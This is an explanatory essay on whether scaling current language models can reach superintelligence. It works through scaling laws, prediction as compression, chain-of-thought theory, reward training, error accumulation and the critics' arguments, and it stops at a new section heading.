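# Can today's language models be extrapolated to superintelligence? The dispute over reasoning, understanding and goals

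## What is being extrapolated, and what do the two sides claim?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and no such system exists yet. Many people who build language models expect that more of what they are already doing will lead to superintelligence, some within a few years. Other researchers think this expectation rests on a bad extrapolation.

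The scaling argument is the view that scaling up current methods (data, computing power and training by reward) will produce genuine general reasoning and, in time, superintelligence. The gap objection is the view that current methods lack some capacity that more scale will not supply, so the extrapolation fails. Critics disagree about which capacity is missing, but they usually name reasoning, understanding or the formation of goals. Many also name reliability, since a system that does something once in a demonstration may not do it every day at work.

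### How developers build a language model

Training starts with pretraining. Developers gather trillions of words and split them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. Nobody writes in any rules of grammar or arithmetic. The average penalty falls smoothly as the network, the data and the computing power grow, and researchers call this measured regularity a scaling law.

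Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Some tasks are checkable, meaning they can be graded automatically. For example, tests can grade a program and a proof checker can grade a proof. In a judgement task, such as choosing a research direction, success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so developers must rely on human ratings or on a second model that imitates those ratings.

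Developers have added two things to the basic language model, chains of thought and agents. A model needs one pass of computation through the network for each token it writes, so a model that must answer at once can do very little computation. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it gets another pass for each token of working and can build on what it has already written. Developers can therefore also increase the computing power used when the model answers. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command, perhaps thousands of times.

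Superintelligence is defined by ability. The blogger Zvi, in *The Three AI Pills*, describes an AI that does approximately everything better than you do, and adds that this does not imply omnipotence or omniscience. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses the term for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

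### The inference in five steps

Set out in order, the scaling argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models already do impressive things, such as writing working software and proving theorems.
2. Their scores on tests rise steadily as developers put in more resources.
3. The rise will continue.
4. What the scores measure is general ability, and not merely skill at the tests.
5. So general ability will in time pass that of the best humans at virtually everything, which is superintelligence.

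Altman combined steps 2 to 4 in one sentence of his post *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and steady progress requires exponentially growing spending. Altman expects that spending to happen because he thinks the economic value of each added amount of intelligence grows even faster.

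Each alleged gap affects different steps in the chain. The gap in reasoning affects steps 1 and 4. If a model solves a problem by matching it to similar problems in its training text, step 1 misdescribes the achievement, and the score will not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problems. The gap in understanding affects step 4, because a model might reach right answers through statistical shortcuts, without a world model (an internal representation of how some part of the world works that it can use for new questions).

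Goal formation, meaning arriving at one's own aims and holding them over time, bears on step 5. Every benchmark sets the model's aim, so a rising score is no evidence either way about whether a model could find an aim for itself. Whether this leaves a gap in the argument depends on whether the definition of superintelligence counts deciding what is worth doing as a cognitive task or lets humans supply the aims. Reliability bears on step 1, because a demonstration shows only that a system can do a thing at least once.

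None of these gaps affects step 3, but that step has its own critics. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats a warning he first gave in 2022 that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding, much as Moore's law for computer chips arguably began to slow after decades.

### Do the scores measure one thing?

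The argument depends most on step 4. The sharpest recent exchange over it was in autumn 2026, between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans to clever humans to machines. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited by what observation and experiment have supplied.

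In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument depends on no deeper philosophical claim. He cited a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores, across tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. He granted that models are uneven, but thought that a system which keeps improving will eventually beat humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. He also allowed that the improvement will level off somewhere, but saw no good argument that it will do so just below human level.

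He also borrowed a joke from a 2017 spoof paper, which "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has many dimensions.

The joke works against part of Pinker's case, because saying that one system surpasses another on every dimension requires only ranking them on each, with no common unit. Altman's formula requires more, because, as Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues, "linearly increasing intelligence" makes sense only on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts, and nobody has shown that intelligence has such a scale. The same objection applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who ranked GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a clever high-school pupil and then extrapolated the trend.

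Alexander's argument does not depend on the scale, but the choice of tests is a harder problem for him. A factor that explains 80% of benchmark variance covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and these are mostly abilities that are easy to score. The factor may also reflect little more than laboratories increasing everything at once, so that a newer model has had more of every kind of training. That would be good enough for extrapolation, provided the extra training keeps improving the abilities that nobody tests. The two men disagree about whether it does, and the 80% figure cannot settle the question.

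### Pretraining alone, or the whole recipe?

Much of the dispute over whether "scaling" has worked arises because people use the word for two different claims. The narrow claim is that scaling pretraining, with bigger networks, more text and more chips, is enough. The broad claim is that scaling all of today's methods, including reinforcement learning, chains of thought and agents, is enough.

The narrow claim had adherents. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", and Marcus reports that one can buy T-shirts with the slogan "scale is all you need". By February 2025 Marcus judged that pure scaling had failed. He cited Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company that had fifteen times the computing power of its predecessor and still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. He also cited OpenAI's tacit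 admission that bigger clusters and more data would not by themselves produce GPT-5. Some of his evidence was weak, such as the cancellation of a wearable gadget, but by then the leading companies had already moved beyond pure scaling by adding reinforcement learning and long chains of thought.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he never held the narrow claim. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel, he described a memo he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed seven things that matter, including raw computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can scale without limit, such as predicting text or reaching a goal for reward. Amodei reports that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern as pretraining did, with scores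 on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Altman also makes the broader claim, because his formula counts the computing power used in answering. In June 2025 he wrote that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence".

Refuting the narrow claim does not refute the broad one. But critics can fairly ask whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought continued the existing recipe or was the kind of new idea they had said was necessary. The broad claim can be tested only if its defenders say in advance what the recipe includes, because it could never fail if every future invention counted as part of it.

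Patel put an objection of this kind to Amodei, drawing on the computer scientist Richard Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton's essay, is a founding text for the scaling camp because it argues that general methods which exploit computing power beat hand-built ones. Sutton nonetheless doubts language models. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars and specially built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Amodei called the difference between how people and models learn a genuine puzzle that probably does not matter. He suggested that pretraining is somewhere between human learning and human evolution, which equipped the brain before any individual began to learn. He said that the practice environments are meant to produce breadth, and that GPT-2 generalised where GPT-1 had not because its training text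 covered far more of the internet.

Amodei is 90% confident of reaching what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt is about tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Marcus also doubts that the success of the newer methods will extend to the open-ended world. He argues that companies show them off on mathematics and code because they can generate masses of verified data there. Amodei says he already sees the success extending, and this disagreement is closer to a question of fact than most in the dispute.

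The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on a third route. Its scenario "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote, was published in April 2025. The scenario has AGI arriving in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028, according to Metacast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, the present recipe only has to produce AI that can do AI research, and that AI then finds whatever else is needed for superintelligence. This requires less of current methods, and a gap in their abilities would matter only if it stopped the automated researchers too. A critic will reply that choosing what to investigate is a judgement task, and so is one of the tasks current methods may not be able to master.

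### The critics do not all make the same objection

Marcus argues that current methods lack genuine comprehension and that scale will not add it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees about language models but for a different reason, and in 2022 he publicly mocked Marcus for writing that deep learning was hitting a wall. LeCun holds that a system which learns mostly from text will not acquire an adequate world model. He still favours large neural networks, but wants them to learn by predicting what happens in video and in physical surroundings.

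In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the conclusion more than to the premises. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they separate progress in methods from the building of applications and from adoption, each of which has its own limits on speed. The world they describe contains AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but they expect its transformative effects to take decades. Similarly, Gautam Mukunda notes in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that the scientists at Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% went to plants that made uranium and plutonium. His comparison bears on how much a superintelligence could accomplish and how quickly, but it is not evidence against the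 possibility of building one.

The philosopher Dan Williams takes a middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He breaks the forecasters' outlook into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Williams is sceptical of the predictions, but he thinks the best arguments against them, including his own, count against their speed and scale but not their direction. Self-improvement may be slower than the forecasters think, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the change more gradual. He also insists that a responsible sceptic must allow that the forecasters may be right.

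That is much less than the gap objection requires. If Williams is correct, the missing capacities make the extrapolation slower and rougher but do not defeat it, so a critic who wants to refute it has to name a capacity that will never arrive.

### The monkey in the tree

The objection is older than language models. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, took the phrase "first-step fallacy" from the mathematician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It refers to the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards true AI since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

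Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the argument in the era of deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She noted that enthusiasts had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 each as a first step towards general intelligence. She also cited a long record of failed forecasts, such as Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle was common sense. She also made a point about benchmarks that counts against step 4. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, and by 2021 machines had outscored humans on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, but they could do so partly through shortcuts, without the general skill.

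The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon fits Deep Blue well, since nothing in a chess program could be used for translation or medicine. It fits less well when one system, given more resources, improves at hundreds of unrelated tasks together, because the monkey improves only at climbing. In 2021 Mitchell left open whether more layers and more data might produce understanding. The analogy still shows that steady progress does not reveal where progress will end, but for the same reason sceptics cannot infer that it will stop before superintelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell still maintains that AI does not think or reason as humans do, and asks for better ways to measure it. A system could reason quite unlike a human and still outperform one, so her claim defeats the extrapolation only if the unfamiliar way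 of reasoning fails on problems that the tests leave out.

### What models can do in December 2026

In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Earlier in the year OpenAI's models had solved another million-dollar Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Williams adds that AI systems have found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. The time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the best models complete half the time, has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. The research organisation METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that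 AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. Mukunda finds the technology strongest in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong, and weaker where results are slow and hard to interpret, as in the search for a cure for cancer.

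## Why would learning to predict text produce reasoning?

The scaling argument starts from the claim that a network can learn to reason by learning to predict the next word. Its defenders cite measurements of how prediction improves with scale, and they argue that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it. They rely on chains of thought and reinforcement learning to supply what prediction alone does not. Several critics have replied with formal arguments that some part of this cannot work.

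### What a scaling law measures

The penalty that pretraining reduces, averaged over a text, is the prediction loss. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, based on all the tokens before it. If the loss L uses natural logarithms, e^(−L) is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

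Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this loss for transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. As they increased the computing power C, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times. The returns diminish steeply but predictably. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their trends over more than six orders of magnitude, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

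Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what people write. The other two terms are the cost of having a finite network and finite data. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

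These constants give a rough answer to what a tenfold increase in computing power buys. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's group built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and the best use of extra computing power is to raise N and D about equally. With ten times the power, each grows about 3.2 times, and

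L = 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921

Using ten times the computing power raises the typical probability for the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. That small increase removes a third of the loss that a perfect predictor could remove. Small gains per token also multiply over a passage, so the larger model gives a real passage of a thousand tokens a probability about 10^23 times higher than the smaller one does.

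Marcus's warning that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, fits the history of these formulas. Kaplan's group had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann's group gave different advice and tested it by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla performed clearly better, so in this case the error in the law had made models worse than they could have been. Besiroglu and colleagues also corrected the fit, which raised the estimate of the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82. That is a large change, since the corrected formula puts Chinchilla only about 0.16 above the floor.

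Theory does not settle the matter. Hoffmann and colleagues used exponents of one half, taken from results on simpler networks, as a guide, but measured 0.34 and 0.28. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is still unclear why the loss falls as a power law.

### Why a lower loss does not tell you which abilities a model has

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose a skill matters for only one token in 10,000, and a new model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, up from 1% in the previous model. To a user, the skill would seem to appear suddenly. But the average loss would fall by only log(90)/10,000, or 0.00045, which is less than a hundredth of the drop from the tenfold increase above and too small to see on the loss curve.

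A comment in the discussion thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* argues more generally that the smooth curve is probably the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped curves, each with its own plateaus and breakthroughs, and that a forecaster can't tell from a straight line on a graph at what loss a model could hack computers. So even if step 3 of the scaling argument, that the rise will continue, is true of the loss, it leaves open which abilities will come with it. Inferring reasoning from a lower loss requires an account of what a network must do internally to predict well.

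### Prediction as compression

Prediction and data compression are nearly the same task. A compression program can give short codes to tokens to which a model assigns high probability and long codes to the rest. With the best coding, a token of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a text's compressed length is the model's total loss on it. Strictly, the compressed length should also include the model's size, but *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that this becomes negligible when the model compresses enough text.

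Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, but what it learned was not specific to English sentences, because it could also compress images and audio. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), it shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

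Compression bears on reasoning because the most compact way to store data is often to store the process that made it. A training text might be full of sums of two ten-digit numbers, with their answers. There are about 10^20 such pairs, far too many for a network to memorise. A network that cannot add has a prediction loss of about 2.3 for each digit of an answer, since ten digits are equally likely. A network that can add has almost no loss, so training favours changes that enable the network to add.

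The same example shows a weakness in the argument. A network that adds each column and ignores the carry is left with two possible answers for each digit, and its penalty is about 0.7 per digit. If it also looks at the next column to the right, it can work out the carry nine times in ten, and the penalty falls to about 0.07. That removes 97% of the original penalty, but the network still hasn't learned to add properly and will get more than a third of the full sums wrong. The pressure to learn the real method is weakest at the end, when the remaining errors add little to the penalty.

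Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the day after GPT-4's release. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal, and the task is to predict the next word. To do better than guess, a predictor must follow the clues. Sutskever claims more generally that text is a projection of the world, and that as a network gets better at predicting text, it learns a sharper representation of the people and events behind it.

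He also had some early evidence. OpenAI had trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Nobody had trained the network to track sentiment, but knowing it helps predict what comes next.

A network need not do everything that a perfect predictor of the novel would have to do. If there are ten suspects, raising the probability of the right name from 10% to 90% reduces the loss on that token by 2.2, or about 0.00002 per token when averaged over a novel of 130,000 tokens. The network might reduce its loss more by learning how the author uses commas. It might also form a useful representation of the plot without understanding what the words mean. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of text alone.

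Language models can be turned into very good compressors, but turning ordinary compressors into language models gives poor results. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that, roughly, good language models are equivalent to good compression schemes of a type called monotone. The slogan that compression is intelligence therefore needs a qualification. This does little harm to Sutskever's argument, which requires only that good prediction gives good compression.

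Training a network to predict human text does not limit it to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can multiply two large primes, print the product, and then print the two primes. Writing that line is easy, but predicting the end of it requires factoring the product. Reports of experiments and current events also contain facts that their authors looked up but a predictor has to work out. In an interview with Sutskever, Patel questioned whether a predictor could be better than the people whose text it predicts. Sutskever argued that it could, because a good enough network could extrapolate how a person of exceptional insight would behave, even if no such person existed. That is speculative, and nothing guarantees that a network will exceed human ability.

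### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay gives the scaling camp a historical reason for optimism. Deep Blue won at chess with massive search, after other researchers had tried to build in the understanding of grandmasters. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods that could use more computing power similarly overtook those that relied more on human knowledge. Sutton names two general methods that scale this way, search and learning.

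Kaplan and colleagues found something close to the bitter lesson in pretraining. A network's size affected its loss far more than its shape did. With the number of parameters fixed, they could vary the network's proportions by a factor of 40 and change the loss only slightly.

The essay generalizes from a handful of fields, each with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. It gives less reason to expect the same pattern where nobody can say what success is. The winning methods also relied on human ideas. Convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, are built on the assumption that a feature looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. So the lesson is good evidence that general methods will beat specialized ones, but weaker evidence that no new general methods will be needed.

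### What writing out the steps adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the one before. A model that must answer immediately can therefore take only a fixed number of consecutive steps, however long the question. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups a thousand times. Following the ball is simple, but the obvious method takes a thousand consecutive steps, so a network with a hundred layers needs a method that does them in parallel.

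In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that how much a chain of thought helps a transformer depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write and use as input. Earlier theoretical work had identified simple problems that a transformer cannot solve for inputs of every length if it answers immediately, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected, or simulating a machine with a fixed set of states, like the game with the cups. Those earlier results rest partly on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

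| Intermediate steps allowed, for an input of length n | What the transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Also every problem that a machine with a fixed set of states can solve |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

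The last two rows assume small changes to the standard design. With those changes and enough room to write intermediate steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any ordinary efficient algorithm.

The theorem is about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. Training may not find that setting, and a model may write plausible steps that don't help it reach the answer. Harder problems also need longer chains of reasoning, so each answer takes more computing power.

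### From imitation to reward

Pretraining teaches a model to write what a person would probably have written next, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks instead strengthens whatever steps led to a correct answer, whether or not any human ever reasoned that way. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a few thousand attempts will usually include a success, and training can make that rare line of reasoning common. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, showed that such a process can exceed human level. It learned only by playing against itself and surpassed an earlier version that had also learned from human games.

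In 2023 Sutskever told Huang that the stage after pretraining showed the network how it should behave and did not teach it new knowledge. That was fair for the methods of the time, which mostly rewarded answers that people liked. The case that models can go beyond imitation depends on rewarding correct solutions.

Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt takes thousands of tokens. Learning by reward therefore takes a lot of computation. It also needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally, because training has nothing to strengthen if every attempt fails. This is one reason why better pretraining still matters. Experiments are needed to determine whether reward creates new reasoning or only makes existing reasoning more frequent.

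Test scores rose faster once developers combined reward with long chains of thought. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. After the first models trained this way appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A separate Epoch AI analysis found a one-time jump followed by a trend two to three times faster, though the group could not determine a precise growth rate.

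### Do small errors add up to certain failure?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that systems that generate text one token at a time have a flaw that more training will not fix. Suppose each token has probability e of introducing an error, and the answer can't recover from an error once it occurs. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

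| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that every error is fatal is doubtful. People often make slips in long calculations and still finish them, because they go back and correct the slips. A model with a chain of thought can do the same, since its earlier steps remain in its text. Suppose it makes an error at 1% of its tokens but later corrects 99% of those errors. Uncorrected errors then occur at 0.01% of tokens, which moves the model from the top row of the table to the bottom one and raises its chance of success over 1,000 tokens from 0.004% to 90%.

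LeCun's conclusion survives in a weaker form. Some errors still go uncaught, and for those the chance of a correct result still decays exponentially, but over longer outputs. An agent that deletes the wrong files, for example, may be unable to undo it. In practice, success depends on how often a model catches its errors, which is easiest with an outside check such as a program's tests or a proof checker. The 88 hours of work on the Navier–Stokes problem could hardly have succeeded if one wrong token anywhere had been fatal. But errors in mathematics are unusually easy to find, so the result is weaker evidence about work in which a wrong step can go unnoticed for months.

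The formula also helps explain why abilities appear suddenly. If the error rate per token falls steadily from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of finishing a 1,000-token task rises from almost zero to 37%. Gradual improvement in prediction therefore looks sudden to anyone who measures only completed tasks.

### Is learning human-like thought intractable?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can sample examples of how people behave in various situations and use any learning method. The engineer must find, in a feasible amount of time, a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, beating chance by more than a negligible margin. They prove that a method that could always do this efficiently would also solve problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. They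 conclude that learning from data will not produce human-like AI in practice.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples a system learns from. The proof covers learners that must handle any distribution of situations and behaviours, including artificial ones that hide a hard puzzle, whereas human behaviour is one particular distribution. To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that the problem is still hard under that definition, and allow for the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which may suit human data well.

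Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof's practical conclusion. The proof uses no specific fact about people, so the same reasoning would also rule out learning to recognise faces or translate French, and networks have learned both. The proof still shows that no efficient learning method works for all possible data, but that is compatible with the scaling camp's view.

### Do the hallucination theorems set a limit?

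Other theorems concern hallucinations, the false statements that language models make. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers. They list the possible models and construct a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on one question, from the second model's on another, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one question. But they choose the correct answers specifically to make each model wrong, and the same construction works against any computable system, including human brains if they are computable.

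Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model either saw them in training or has to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a base model, which has had only pretraining, gets such facts wrong. The bound is roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match its training data and that it always answers. Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid the errors by admitting that it does not know, and they blame tests that give no credit for doing so.

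Neither theorem limits how well a system can reason. Superintelligence requires a system to far exceed the best humans, who also make false statements. The theorems would refute a claim that AI will be infallible, but the scaling argument does not depend on that claim.

### Is pretraining still improving?

When Marcus judged in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed, outsiders could not check because the leading companies kept their prediction losses secret. Late in 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for its base models, given as log-perplexity, another name for prediction loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on.

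| OpenAI base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chains of thought |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The probabilities assume natural logarithms. The figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's, which come from a different mixture of text.

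The loss has fallen nearly twice as much since GPT-4 as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but unevenly. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored nearly the same. The main exception between them was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as GPT-5.5. So OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and chains of thought. From GPT-5.3 onward the loss fell steeply. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. The plateau Marcus described was real, at least at OpenAI, but it ended within about a year.

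Microsoft's result suggests the improvement is not unique to OpenAI. The company tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, split into tokens the same way, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

The plateau may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting text into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible because the test text is small.

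Pachocki treats the falling loss as the main source of new abilities, and reports that his colleagues solved one open problem after another once they upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76. The link is plausible, but the data cannot establish it. From 2023 to 2025, abilities grew enormously while the loss hardly moved, and Pachocki notes that a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering the loss. In 2026 the loss fell, but other parts of the recipe improved too, so the data cannot separate their effects. A low loss also does not guarantee accuracy, as researchers at Google DeepMind object in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and the theorem of Kalai and colleagues gives a reason why.

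Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's test text. Pachocki expects that as models approach that floor, progress on the loss will appear to slow while each small improvement brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a slowing loss curve would no longer be evidence that pretraining has stopped producing new abilities. His claim would be easier to test if he could name the abilities a model with a loss of 0.70 should have, but he writes that he does not know what they will be.

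## Do language models reason, or repeat patterns they have seen?

A correct answer does not show how a model found it. A model that says a train covering 60 miles in 40 minutes travels at 90 miles an hour may have seen that exact question in training, followed the pattern of thousands of similar questions, or worked out the speed from the facts given. To tell recall from reasoning, researchers change a question in a controlled way and check whether the model still succeeds.

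Changing the names and numbers in a problem does not change its logic, so a system that reasons should do equally well on the new version. Adding an irrelevant fact should also make no difference. A longer version of the problem needs more steps but no new idea. An unfamiliar rule, such as arithmetic in base nine, makes remembered answers wrong, so only a system that can apply the rule will succeed.

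The line between recall and reasoning is not sharp. A child who learned long division by rote can divide numbers that appear in no textbook, and most people would count that as some kind of reasoning. People also make more mistakes on strange or long problems, so a drop in a model's score on such problems is evidence against reasoning only if it is larger than the added difficulty can explain.

### New numbers and irrelevant facts

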